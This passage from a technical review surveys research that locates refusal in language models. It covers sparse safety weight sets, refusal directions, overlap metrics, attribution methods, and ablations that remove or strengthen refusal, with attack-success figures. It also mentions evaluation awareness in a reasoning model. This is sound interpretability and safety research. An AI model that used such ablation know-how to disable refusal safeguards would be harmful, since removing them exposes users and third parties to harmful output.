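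The 3% that Wei and colleagues found must also depend on the axes. If they had rotated Llama-2 first, their method would have selected different entries, and perhaps more or fewer of them. Their result still holds for the model as Meta released it, which is what matters to someone who wants to protect or attack that model. The original axes may also not be arbitrary, since common training methods adjust each weight separately and may favour some axes over others. But a percentage of weight entries does not measure how complicated a model's safety mechanism is. Rank-One Safety Injection depends on the axes too, because it averages over coordinates, so applying it to a rotated copy would give a different edit.

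### Why MLP units survive the rotation

A rotation of the residual stream changes the numbers in a unit's read and write vectors but not the unit's activity on any prompt. The hidden values can't be rotated this way. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (2025) points out that a rotation can pass through a hidden layer only if the layer's nonlinear function gives the same result before and after rotation, which the usual functions don't.

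For example, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the function does not change, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

Rotating the axes of the stream can therefore change Wei and colleagues' share of weight entries, but not Chen and colleagues' share of MLP units. A rotation keeps the rows of a gate or up matrix separate, because each row belongs to one MLP unit, but it mixes the rows of a down matrix, because each row corresponds to one axis of the stream. An attention head also stays intact as a whole, but the values inside it have no fixed axes, and Gu and colleagues apply a second rotation there.

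### When one mechanism would satisfy both claims

Both claims would describe the same mechanism if a few MLP units supplied the refusal direction. The total amount of r̂ that MLP units add to the stream is

```
Σ  mⱼ (vⱼ · r̂)
```

where mⱼ is the activity of unit j and vⱼ is its write vector. Harmful prompts would have to activate a small group of units that account for most of this sum, and what the group writes would have to add up to a vector close to r̂. No other part of the model, including attention, could supply enough r̂ to cause a refusal without them. Later layers would have to base the refusal on the amount of r̂. Then switching off the units would remove the direction, and removing the direction would cancel what the units do. For both edits to be specific, ordinary tasks would also have to depend little on either the units or the direction.

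The units' write vectors don't all have to point along r̂. Suppose each unit has an activity of 1 and a write vector of length 1, with a cosine of only 0.1 with r̂, and that the vectors are otherwise random. The parts along r̂ add up, while the other parts mostly cancel:

| Number of units | Sum along r̂ | Typical length of the rest | Cosine of the total with r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.1 |
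| 100 | 10 | 9.95 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 99.5 | 0.995 |

With 10,000 units, write vectors that are only weakly aligned with the refusal direction are enough to produce an almost pure refusal signal. Ten units would need much stronger alignment. So if a set of safety weights acts by writing the refusal direction, the smaller the set, the more closely its write vectors have to match that direction.

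The two objects can also coincide because of how researchers select the weights. *From Detection to Refusal* selects its safety neurons by how much they write along a refusal direction, so their alignment with that direction follows from the selection method. Strengthening these neurons together with the selected attention heads raised the average rate of safe responses under attack from 43.2% to 69.7% across six models, which shows that such units do affect safety. To find out whether the two claims describe the same mechanism, researchers have to select the weights without using the direction and then measure what those weights write.

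## Do different methods and datasets find the same weights?

To measure what a set of safety weights writes to the residual stream, researchers first need a definite set. If a method selects different weights when it uses a different list of harmful requests, a comparison between one set and the refusal direction might not hold for the other. A few studies have measured how much such sets overlap, but their results mean little without an estimate of the overlap expected by chance.

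### Measures of overlap

The Jaccard index, also called intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of weights that two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

```
J(A, B)  =  |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|
```

The Jaccard index J is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. For partly overlapping sets of equal size, J is lower than the fraction of members each set shares with the other, which is 2J/(1 + J). For example, if two sets of 100 weights have 50 in common, 150 weights appear in at least one set, so J is 50/150, or 0.33.

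If two sets each contain a random fraction q of a model's weights, a given weight is in both with probability q² and in at least one with probability 2q − q². For large sets, the Jaccard index is therefore close to q/(2 − q), which is about 0.5% when q is 1%, 2.6% when q is 5%, and 18% when q is 30%. When the sets differ in size, the index can't exceed the smaller size divided by the larger, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one.

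Some studies compute a single IoU for many sets, dividing the number of weights that are in every set by the number that are in at least one. This IoU can never be higher than that of any two of the sets, and it can be far lower. For example, if ten sets each leave out a different five weights from a pool of 100, any two sets share 90 weights and have an IoU of 0.9. Only 50 weights are in all ten sets, so the ten-way IoU is 0.5. The chance level for a ten-way IoU is practically zero.

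ActSVD and similar methods select directions instead of entries, so Wei and colleagues used subspace similarity. Let the columns of U₁ and U₂ be perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions:

```
similarity  =  ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)
```

The numerator is the sum of the squared cosines between every vector in one set and every vector in the other. The result is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a d-dimensional space, random subspaces have an average similarity of max(k₁, k₂)/d. For two 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, that is 0.024. The average is much higher in small spaces. Two planes in three-dimensional space always share a line, so their similarity is at least 0.5, and for random planes it averages 0.67.

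### Ten datasets, one method at a time

Li and colleagues argue that a safety region should meet three conditions: changing it changes the model's safety, changing it does not affect the model's other abilities, and different sets of harmful prompts lead to the same region. They found that earlier work had hardly tested the last condition, which they call convergent identifiability, and they tested it on four published methods. Wei and colleagues score individual weights with SNIP or Wanda, while Zhao and colleagues select rows and columns. NLSR trains LoRA adapters for safety and selects their largest weights, and SafeLayer searches for a block of neighbouring layers.

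For the first three methods, they used the dataset from the method's original paper and nine samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of harmful questions. A dataset had 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for Zhao and colleagues' method and 2,000 for NLSR. Li and colleagues ran each method on each dataset separately and computed the IoU of the ten resulting sets. They then took out the weights that the same method selected on ordinary instructions, and computed the IoU again. In the table, the second figure is in brackets:

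| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.29–0.42 (0.17–0.24) | 0.28–0.42 (0.15–0.24) | – | 0.30–0.42 (0.20–0.26) | 0.35–0.46 (0.21–0.26) |
| Wanda | 0.57–0.72 (0.27–0.35) | 0.55–0.70 (0.25–0.33) | – | 0.56–0.69 (0.28–0.37) | 0.57–0.69 (0.26–0.37) |
| Rows and columns | 0.62 (0.16) | – | 0.58 (0.19) | 0.57 (0.17) | 0.48 (0.14) |
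| NLSR | – | – | 0.39 (0.08) | 0.01 (0.001) | 0.45 (0.09) |

The ranges for SNIP and Wanda come from different cut-offs. With SNIP on Llama-2-7B, for example, the IoU was 0.29 when each set contained the top 1% of weights and 0.42 when it contained the top 9%.

NLSR's result for Mistral may look worse than it is, because different pairs of LoRA matrices can have the same product. Two adapters can therefore change the model in exactly the same way even when their largest entries are in different places.

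Li and colleagues could reproduce only the first of SafeLayer's two steps. In that step, activations for harmful and harmless questions began to diverge in the middle layers, at about the same depth for all ten datasets. The second step is supposed to find the exact block of layers. It multiplies the weights in a candidate block by a constant, extends the block one layer at a time, and counts how many harmless but dangerous-sounding questions the model refuses. The count should peak when the block is complete.

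The original evaluation code was unavailable, and neither phrase matching nor a GPT-4 judge reproduced the published refusal count for the unmodified Llama-2 model. When Li and colleagues tried two other lists of questions, the peaks moved. Llama-2 had peaks at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, which doesn't fit one continuous block. So the layers that seemed to control refusal varied, even though the depth at which a model's activations separate harmful from harmless requests was stable.

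### What the ten-way figures mean

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable region that is independent of the dataset. An IoU of 0.29 is far from 1, but it is also much higher than chance. If the ten SNIP sets for Llama-2-7B had been random selections of 1% of the weights, we would expect no weight to be in all ten. Instead, at least 29% of each set, or about 19 million weights, was in all ten. Any two of the sets must have shared at least 45% of their members.

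Much of this agreement probably has little to do with safety, though. One factor in a Wanda score, the size of the weight, is the same for every dataset. Wanda sets would therefore overlap a good deal on any text, which may be why they overlap more than SNIP sets do. A useful control would be to compute the sets from ten samples of harmless text on a single topic, such as cooking. If these sets overlapped just as much, the figures in the table would reflect the scoring method rather than safety.

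The drop after removing utility weights supports the same conclusion. If Zhao and colleagues' method selects a total of 100 rows and columns of Llama-2-7B across the ten datasets, all ten sets share 62 of them. For the IoU to fall to 0.16, the removal must eliminate at least 55 of those 62, leaving 7 shared out of 45. So nearly 90% of the shared rows and columns also mattered for ordinary instructions. With SNIP, using the top 1% of weights for safety and the top 2% for utility, the same calculation gives at least 46%. The remaining weights still overlap far more than chance would predict, but the most stable part of a safety weight set is largely not specific to safety.

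Nine of the ten datasets also came from one source, which limited their variety. Li and colleagues show the effect of this for Zhao and colleagues' method on Llama-3-8B, after removing utility weights. When they added the datasets one by one, the last addition lowered the IoU by 3.3% if it was a PKU-SafeRLHF sample and by 23.7% if it was the original dataset. The weights found with ten more varied datasets might have overlapped even less.

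They also built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. SNIP and Wanda found more similar weights for datasets with more similar questions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. These figures come from only five topics, or ten pairs, and some could be due to chance. For Zhao and colleagues' method, with 12 topics, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28.

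Some of the disagreement may be noise from small samples. Eswar and colleagues ranked the rows of Llama-3.1-8B by their importance for ordinary text, using an attribution method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The 10% of rows selected using 8 text samples had a Jaccard index of 0.51 with the 10% selected using 128, and the index was 0.81 when 64 samples were used instead of 8. The smaller samples were part of the larger one, which raises the figures, but the trend suggests that 128 examples may be too few to settle which weights a method selects.

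A method can select the same weights on different datasets and still select the wrong ones. In the same study, a row-level version of Wanda selected almost identical rows on two different collections of text, with a Jaccard index of 0.99 at a cut-off of 30%. Yet removing the 30% of rows it ranked least important raised the model's perplexity from about 11 to 360,000, while removing the 30% ranked least important by LRP raised it to 830. Wei and colleagues rank single entries within each row, so this failure may not apply to their sets. But it shows that a ranking can be stable because it depends mostly on fixed properties of the weights, such as their size, and not on what those weights do.

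### Two methods that select different rows

Li and colleagues compared datasets within each method but did not compare the methods with each other. Eswar and colleagues compared two methods, LRP and integrated gradients (IG). LRP starts from the model's output and passes credit for it backwards, layer by layer. IG averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one.

They applied both methods to 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for each of five kinds of harm. For every weight row, they estimated how strongly it pushes the model towards opening words like "Sure" and away from words like "Unfortunately". They then converted these estimates to ranks within each layer and combined them:

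```
score(row)  =  rank on harmful prompts  −  rank on harmless prompts  −  λ × rank for ordinary text
```

A high-scoring row promotes compliance with harmful requests in particular and matters relatively little for ordinary text. Zeroing the highest-scoring rows should therefore make the model refuse more often.

Across four models and five kinds of harm, the top 1% of rows by LRP and the top 1% by IG had Jaccard indices between 0.030 and 0.059, much higher than the index of about 0.005 expected by chance. Because the two sets are equal in size, these indices mean that the methods share between 6% and 11% of their top rows and differ on about nine in ten. Eswar and colleagues report the overlap as three to six of every 100 top-ranked rows, but they treat the Jaccard index as if it were the percentage of each set that is shared.

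Both sets of rows nonetheless made the models refuse. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing 2% of rows chosen by LRP raised the refusal rate on hate requests from 49% to 82%, and zeroing 0.5% chosen by IG raised it to 84%. (The edits used different cut-offs from the overlap figures, so the overlap between the edits themselves may differ somewhat.) To check that the choice of rows mattered and not just the choice of layers, Eswar and colleagues also zeroed random rows, taking the same number from each layer as LRP had. They ran this control only for LRP on Llama-3.1-8B:

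| Requests | Rows zeroed | Refusal, LRP's rows | Refusal, random rows in the same layers | School mathematics with LRP's rows zeroed (51% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% | 29% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% | 19% |
| Adult | 1% | 50% | 4% | 23% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% | 0% |

The results for hate and crime are good evidence that the particular rows matter. The medical and legal results are weaker evidence, because a model that can no longer solve any of the mathematics problems is badly damaged. None of the edits was very precise. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, LRP and IG edits raised the refusal rate from about 30% to between 57% and 88%.

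LRP and IG select different rows partly because they favour different depths. For hate requests in Llama-3.1-8B, 44% of LRP's top rows were in the last third of the layers, while 40% of IG's were in the first third. But in Qwen3-8B both methods favoured early layers, and their overlap was no higher than in Llama-3.1-8B.

The choice of method can matter more than the choice of dataset. In Qwen3-8B, the rows LRP found for hate and for crime had a Jaccard index of 0.445, about nine times the index between LRP's and IG's rows for hate. The medical and legal rows had an index of 0.287, but neither set had an index above 0.13 with the hate or crime rows.

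Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal occupies a redundant subspace, and link this to the several refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. However, the rows Eswar and colleagues zeroed promote compliance. The experiment shows that removing different sets of these rows can make a model more likely to refuse, but it doesn't locate the rows that produce refusal. Showing that those rows are redundant would require finding several separate sets, each of which stops the model from refusing when removed.

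### Overlap with general ability, by type of layer

Wei and colleagues measured where in Llama-2-7B-Chat the weights for safety overlap most with those for general ability, or utility. In each matrix, they compared the top 5% of entries for safety with the top 5% for utility, both ranked by SNIP. The overlap, measured by the Jaccard index, was lower in MLP layers than in attention layers. They found the same pattern when they compared the top 100 safety directions with the top 100 utility directions from ActSVD. They infer that MLP layers separate safety from utility more clearly.

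Matrix size doesn't fully explain the pattern. The gate and up matrices have 11,008 outputs instead of 4,096, which lowers the chance level for subspace similarity from 2.4% to 0.9%, but the chance level for the Jaccard index is 2.6% for every matrix. MLP layers may separate any two kinds of text better than attention layers do, in which case the pattern wouldn't be specific to safety. Comparing recipes with computer code, for example, would test this.

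Eswar and colleagues also report that the rows they found are concentrated in MLP layers, but a random selection of rows would have looked quite similar. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate and up matrices contained 78% of LRP's top rows and 67% of all the rows in the ranking. In Qwen3-8B, the figures were 69% and 63%.

### Overlap across kinds of harm

Orgad and colleagues compared two sets of refusal weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: their own and a set about 2,600 times larger, found with Wei and colleagues' method. The overlap was 0.02%, the smallest in this literature.

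The 0.02% overlap, which Orgad and colleagues call near zero, is weak evidence that the two methods found different weights, because it is unclear what the figure measures. If it is a Jaccard index, which they use for other comparisons, its maximum would be 1/2,600, or about 0.04%, so 0.02% would mean that about half of the small set lies inside the large one. If it is the share of the small set that lies inside the large one, the two sets are almost completely separate. That would be surprising, because even a random small set would have 1% of its weights inside a larger set that covered 1% of the model.

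Their comparison across kinds of harm concerns the weights that make harmful answers possible, not the weights that produce refusals. In Qwen2.5-14B, the sets of weights for malware and for physical harm overlapped substantially in many layers, while the harm sets had almost no overlap with a set for trivia questions. The procedure may account for part of this difference, because it leaves out of the harm sets any weights that matter for ordinary instructions.

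Even a modest overlap between sets this small is far more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion would share about one weight on average. Orgad and colleagues also selected weights using one kind of harm, left out any prompts that also involved a second kind, and then tested the model on the second. Removing weights found with malware requests, for instance, made the model much worse at producing hate speech. This is better evidence for a shared mechanism than an overlap figure, because it shows that the weights matter for requests that weren't used to select them.

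### Poor methods, redundancy or no region at all

When two safety weight sets differ, the method may be unreliable, the model may contain several sets that can each do the job, or there may be no small set that carries safety. An overlap figure can't distinguish these explanations, since all of them predict low overlap. Interventions can, because the explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers remove the sets:

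| Explanation | Removing each set on its own | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable method | Some sets work poorly, or no better than matched random weights | More examples or a better method bring the sets closer together |
| Redundancy | Each set works, and matched random weights don't | The sets stay different however much data the method uses |
| No small region | No small set works without also damaging other abilities | The effect grows gradually as more weights are removed, whatever the ranking |

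The strongest version of the last explanation does not fit the removal experiments by Arora, Orgad and their colleagues, in which removing small sets of weights had large effects on refusal but did little damage to other abilities. A weaker version remains possible. The importance of weights may fall off gradually, making any cut-off arbitrary, so that weights near it would move in and out of the set from one dataset to the next. Li and colleagues themselves mention that a safety region might have no precise boundary.

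Redundancy doesn't require separate backup mechanisms. Suppose that 100 of a model's million rows each add 1 to a score for complying with a harmful request, and that the model complies only if the total is above 90. Zeroing any ten of these rows makes it refuse. Two methods could therefore each pick ten of them, with no overlap, and both succeed, while ten random rows from the whole model would almost never include even one of the 100. Eswar and colleagues found this same pattern, which the example produces with a single score.

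If the model instead had backup mechanisms, removing one set would leave refusal partly intact, and a new search of the edited model would find further components. The backup components that *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* found in one model fit this pattern.

Li and colleagues did not test whether removing their ten sets changes refusal, and they leave the link between overlap and safety to future work. A researcher could test this by excluding the utility weights, then zeroing only the weights that all ten SNIP sets share and, separately, an equal number that appear in just one set, matched by layer and size. If zeroing only the shared weights stopped refusal, they would form a stable core, which would be the natural thing to compare with a refusal direction. If zeroing either group stopped refusal, the model would be redundant, and the comparison would have to cover several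 sets. If zeroing neither group stopped refusal, the selected weights might matter only in larger groups, or SNIP might be selecting the wrong ones.

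## Do the attributed weights write to the refusal direction?

If refusal depends on both a few weights and one direction, the simplest explanation is that those weights produce that direction. The three main ways to check this can give different results for the same weights.

### Cosines, output shares and projections

The most direct measure is the cosine between an MLP unit's write vector and the refusal direction r̂. In a residual stream of width d, the cosines between random vectors and r̂ have a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.016 for d = 4,096. A cosine of 0.05 would therefore be surprising for a unit that the researcher had chosen in advance. It would be unremarkable for the best of many units, because the largest cosine among n random vectors, ignoring the sign, is about

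```
√( 2 ln(2n) / d )
```

A layer of Llama-2-7B has 11,008 MLP units. Even if their write vectors were random, the most closely aligned one would have a cosine similarity of about 0.07 with any given direction.

The cosine also doesn't measure how active a unit is. If a unit has a high cosine but is equally active on every prompt, it adds nothing to the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

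The next measure also works for scattered weight entries. Suppose that zeroing some entries of a matrix that writes to the stream changes the matrix by D, and that the columns of X are the matrix's inputs on harmful prompts. The share of the resulting change in output that lies along the refusal direction is

```
share  =  ‖r̂ᵀDX‖² / ‖DX‖²
```

By chance, the share would be about 1/d, or 0.024%. A small share can still matter. If the change in output has length 10 and the share is 1%, the part along r̂ has length 1, which is enough to cancel a refusal signal of length 1. Because the share is squared, it also doesn't show whether the edit adds to the refusal signal or reduces it.

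Neither measure covers weights that affect r̂ indirectly, such as those in an early unit that detects harm and activates a later unit. Researchers can test these weights by altering them, rerunning the model and measuring how much the activation's projection on r̂ changes. This functional test works for any weights in the layers before the one where they measure the projection, but it doesn't distinguish weights that write r̂ themselves from weights that act through later ones. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses both approaches. It scores attention heads by how much they write along a refusal direction, and MLP layers by how much the projection changes when their output is set to zero.

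### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have projected a safety weight set selected with SNIP or Wanda onto a refusal direction. It is therefore unknown whether removing Wei and colleagues' sets works by removing r̂.

Only about 30% of the weights in Llama-2-7B are in matrices that write to the residual stream, so the output share could cover only some of the attributed weights. The functional test, which zeroes the weights and measures the change in the projection on r̂, could cover more. If zeroing them removed most of the projection, the two methods would have found parts of the same mechanism. If refusal vanished while the projection stayed the same, the weights might lie in later layers that turn the refusal signal into words, or they might belong to a mechanism that doesn't use r̂.

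*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports related measurements for MLP units. In two of its seven models, the unit that attribution selected was also the one best aligned with the refusal direction in its layer.

The most detailed measurement concerns units selected for a different behaviour. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) studied cases where the reasoning model QwQ-32B writes in its chain of thought that someone may be testing it. They ranked MLP units by how much their activity differed between those sentences and the rest of the same chains of thought. They compared the write vectors of the top units with a refusal direction computed for each layer. They called a unit strongly aligned if the absolute value of its cosine with that direction was in the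 top 0.1% for its layer.

| Units selected | Average cosine, selected units | Average cosine, random units | Strongly aligned, selected units | Strongly aligned, random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0152 | 0.0120 | 0.60% | 0.10% |
| 5,000 | 0.0141 | 0.0121 | 0.58% | 0.09% |
| 30,000 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.37% | 0.09% |

The average absolute cosines are barely above those of random units from the same layers. Strongly aligned units are four to six times as common as in the random sets, but they make up only 111 of the 30,000. The cosines alone would suggest that the 30,000 units have little to do with refusal.

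An intervention gave a different result. Feng and colleagues held the top 20,000 units at their average activity from sentences that didn't mention testing, and the model's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 59.7% to 50.4%. They then repeated the edit but put back whatever it had removed along the refusal directions. This restored 48% of the lost refusals, with a 95% interval of 31% to 64%. With 10,000 units, refusals fell less and the restored share was 57%.

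So roughly half of the effect on refusal passed through the refusal directions, even though a typical unit in the set was hardly aligned with them. The few strongly aligned units may account for much of this, and many small contributions can also add up. Units with positive and negative cosines can push in the same direction if the positive ones become more active when the model mentions testing and the negative ones become less active.

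These units affect refusal only moderately, and the result comes from one model. Feng and colleagues also didn't check that removing each layer's direction stops refusal. But researchers could apply their restoration test to a safety weight set. The test is more informative than a cosine similarity because it measures how much of the change in behaviour depends on r̂.

### What a training step changes

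The same question applies to weight changes from training. Labunets, who linked repetitive refusals in OLMo-2-1B to a low stable rank, also compared the direction of such changes with the refusal direction. For each harmful prompt, Labunets computed a small training step towards the first word of a given answer and recorded how the step moved the activation at the end of the prompt. The answers were refusals, answers that the model gave with its refusal direction removed, or random English words.

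In layer 7, one of the middle layers where removing the refusal direction works best, steps towards refusals moved the average activation along that direction, and steps towards the other two kinds of answer moved it the opposite way. The main axis of the changes had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance in a stream of width 2,048. About a third of that axis's squared length (0.56² ≈ 0.31) therefore lies along the refusal direction.

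The variation around the average agreed less well. Labunets compared the subspace of this variation with the subspace in which activations vary across harmful prompts. In the last layer, the overlap was larger for refusals than for other answers in every dataset. In layer 7, the overlap was smaller and depended more on the prompts than on whether the answers were refusals, so some of it may reflect the prompts' topics.

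All these steps start from a finished model that already refuses, so they may use its existing refusal mechanism. They show that pushing this model towards refusal moves its activations partly along r̂, but not that its original training created r̂ in this way. Labunets also didn't examine which weights produced the movement, so the result doesn't connect r̂ to any small set of weights.

### Which layers assemble the direction

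Another approach starts from the refusal direction and finds the model components that write to it. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) did this for four open models in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*. Their components are whole attention and MLP layers, each of which can hold many millions of weights.

For each model, they chose the layer at which removing r̂ from the residual stream worked best. They then removed r̂ from the output of each earlier component instead, and dropped components from this edit one at a time for as long as it still worked. Between 28% and 48% of the components were enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the original effect:

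| Model | Attention layers kept | MLP layers kept | Share of earlier components | Effect reproduced | Attack success using only the other components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 8 | 48% | 88% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 | 9 | 38% | 97% | 3.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | 8 | 29% | 101% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 7 | 28% | 91% | 34.6% |

The last column shows the effect of removing r̂ only from the dropped components. This did almost nothing in Gemma and Phi, but it stopped a fair number of refusals in Qwen, so the signal is less concentrated in that model.

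Siu and colleagues also measured how much of r̂ each component supplies. The residual stream is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts is the sum of those components' average differences. The components they kept supplied only 50% to 63% of r̂. In Gemma and Phi, removing r̂ from these components stopped most refusals, while removing it from the other components had almost no effect. In Qwen, two of the MLP layers they kept write against r̂ on average, yet leaving them out of the edit would have lowered attack success by about 10 percentage points. A component's share of r̂ is therefore only a rough guide to how much refusal depends on it.

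Siu and colleagues found that in each model, 51% to 54% of the coordinates of r̂ held 95% of its squared length, and an edit that used only these coordinates kept most of its effect. They take this as evidence that refusal is partly aligned with the axes of the residual stream. But by this measure, r̂ is hardly more concentrated than a direction whose coordinates are drawn at random from a normal distribution, where about 55% of the coordinates would hold 95% of the squared length.

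Their control is inconclusive. They rotated r̂ at random, left the activations unchanged, and found that the edit no longer worked. But a randomly rotated r̂ is a random direction, and removing a random direction does little however many coordinates the edit uses. A fairer control would rotate the whole model in a way that preserves its behaviour, then check whether removing r̂ takes more coordinates than before.

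They also found that the largest coordinates in a component's output are mostly not the largest coordinates of r̂. They conclude that r̂ emerges from the sum of the components' outputs, and that the components don't all write to the same few coordinates. This fits write vectors that are each weakly aligned with r̂, because their parts along r̂ add up while the other parts mostly cancel. However, they averaged each component's output over harmful prompts only, so the average includes whatever the component writes on every prompt, and its largest coordinates may have nothing to do with harm.

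### Heads that carry information about harm

Inferring a component's importance from the information it carries is risky. More than half of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B carry enough information for Wei and colleagues' classifiers to recognise harm, but removing the best-scoring heads damaged safety less than removing the set difference did.

High classifier accuracy on a head's output doesn't imply a high cosine with r̂. The classifier needs only one direction in that output that separates the two kinds of prompt. The attention output matrix may map that direction to almost any direction in the residual stream, and later layers may not use it.

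The same problem affects r̂, because it is a difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Any head that carries information about harm can contribute to this difference, including heads that refusal doesn't depend on. Tracing r̂ to its sources shows which components contribute to the difference, but only an intervention can show which of them the model uses to refuse.

The comparison somewhat favored the set difference, though, because that method selects individual weights and spares those that matter for ordinary tasks, whereas removing a head removes everything the head does. Some of the best-scoring heads may contain weights important for safety alongside many others important for general ability.

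### MLP weights and attention outputs

Studies that score weights tend to point to MLP layers, while studies that trace r̂ back to its sources tend to point to attention. In the safety edits by Eswar and colleagues, for example, only about 15% of the top rows in Llama-3.1-8B came from attention, which contains 24% of all the rows they ranked. But in all four of Siu and colleagues' models, the largest single contributions to r̂ came from attention layers, while the MLP contributions were smaller and spread over more layers.

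*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* gives a similar breakdown for one model. MLPs supplied 38% of what the model wrote along the refusal direction at the position where it decides whether to refuse. Attention probably supplied most of the rest, and its contribution was spread across many heads. The strongest head accounted for 12% of the total by a score of how specifically each head writes refusal, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%.

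The two kinds of study disagree less than they appear to, because they measure different things. Siu and colleagues compute r̂ at the last token before the answer, which belongs to the chat template and is the same for every prompt. Harmful and harmless prompts therefore start with identical activations there, and any difference must come from earlier tokens through attention. MLPs at the last position can strengthen or reshape the difference but can't introduce it. MLPs at earlier positions, such as the word "bomb", may also be important. When attention carries their output to the end of the prompt, an analysis at the last token attributes it to attention. Weight attribution can assign it to the MLP weights, because it estimates how they affect the answer through every position.

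Counting rows also doesn't measure how much each row contributes to r̂. A few attention layers may supply the largest parts of r̂ while many MLP rows each supply a little. Siu and colleagues' selection is consistent with this, since across the four models they had to keep 32 MLP layers but only 13 attention layers.

Subtracting the weights that matter for general ability may leave an even larger share of the remaining weights in MLPs. Wei and colleagues found that the weights for safety and general ability overlap more in attention layers, so the subtraction removes a larger share of the candidates there.

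There is also evidence that attention and MLPs depend on each other. In *From Detection to Refusal*, switching off the MLP units that write most along the refusal direction reduced how much certain later attention heads wrote along it, even though those heads were intact. Switching off the detection heads, which respond to harmful words, had a smaller effect, and switching off random units had little effect.

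The researchers also swapped the output of the detection heads between paired harmful and harmless prompts. In five of six models, this closed between 20% and 71% of the gap in what the later heads wrote along the refusal direction. In the sixth, Llama-3 8B, it closed 18% when they inserted the harmful output into the harmless run, and less than 1% the other way round. So in most of these models, refusal seems to involve attention, then MLPs, then attention again, and researchers may identify either kind of layer depending on which step their method measures.

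The balance also differs between models. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each ordinary MLP with several, called experts, and chooses among them. In a late layer, the experts pushed strongly towards refusal (+9.5), while attention pushed against it (−8.9). These scores measure the effect on the model's choice of a refusal word, which happens after r̂ is written in the middle layers, but they show that attention doesn't always push towards refusal.

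### Separate weight sets and separate directions

Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions. Eswar and colleagues say this predicts their own result, that zeroing any one of several largely different sets of rows can make a model refuse. A model with several such directions might have a separate set of weights for each one. But finding separate sets doesn't show that a model has several directions, because a model with a single direction can have just as many sets.

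If many MLP units write against r̂, and switching off any few of them makes the model refuse, then switching off any one of many separate sets of units will cause refusal, even though there is only one direction. The number of such sets depends on how many units contribute and how close the model already is to refusing, not on the number of directions.

The two methods may also have found rows that affect different steps of the same process. In Llama-3.1-8B, one method favoured early layers and the other late ones. If early rows help the model judge a request and later rows act on that judgement, changing either group could make the model refuse, even though the groups share no rows.

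*From Detection to Refusal* provides a small example of the selected MLP units changing while the refusal direction stays almost the same. The researchers repeated their search five times, each time using a different 80% of their 51 pairs of prompts. Across the six models, the refusal directions from different runs had average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.996. The sets of selected units had Jaccard indices of 0.72 to 0.91, so 5% to 16% of the units changed between runs. Units near the cut-off have similar scores, so a slight change in the direction is enough to replace some of them. This is far less turnover than between Eswar and colleagues' two methods, but it occurred without a second refusal direction.

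*No Single Neuron of Failure* explains redundancy similarly. It treats refusal as a single margin to which many MLP units contribute, and argues that removing a few units does less damage when the contributions are spread more evenly. The researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to spread refusal over more units. When they removed the main units, others took over, and the same happened when they removed the replacements. The paper assumes a single margin for simplicity, so the experiment shows only that one margin is compatible with several successive sets of units.

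Several directions may exist as well, since a single score can't explain the nearly independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found.

Eswar and colleagues' edits could help decide between these explanations. Zeroing a row of a gate or up matrix switches off one MLP unit, so most of the rows they selected correspond to a known write vector. A researcher could apply each edit separately, measure how the projection changes on several independent refusal directions, and then restore one direction at a time, as Feng and colleagues did. If restoring the same direction cancelled the effects of both edits, the two sets of rows would work through one direction. If cancelling each edit's effects required restoring a different direction, that would directly support Eswar and colleagues' interpretation.

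## Is either region specific to safety, and does it last through further training?

Developers often fine-tune a released chat model on their own data, and this can weaken its refusals even when the data is harmless. If safety sits in a few weights or directions, developers could in principle protect those and train the rest of the model freely.

This plan works only if the model can learn a new task without changing the protected region, and if keeping that region unchanged is enough to keep the model refusing. The sparse-weights and low-rank claims don't imply either condition. Both describe one finished model, and their limit c on lost ability covers only what that model can already do.

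### Useful and harmful training along the same directions

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether useful training can avoid a "safety subspace" of the weights. They used two Llama and three Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each matrix, they call the difference between the chat and base versions the alignment update. They built a candidate safety subspace from the top output directions of this update, much as in LoX.

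They then fine-tuned each chat model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful answers. From each resulting update Δ, they kept only the part inside the candidate subspace:

```
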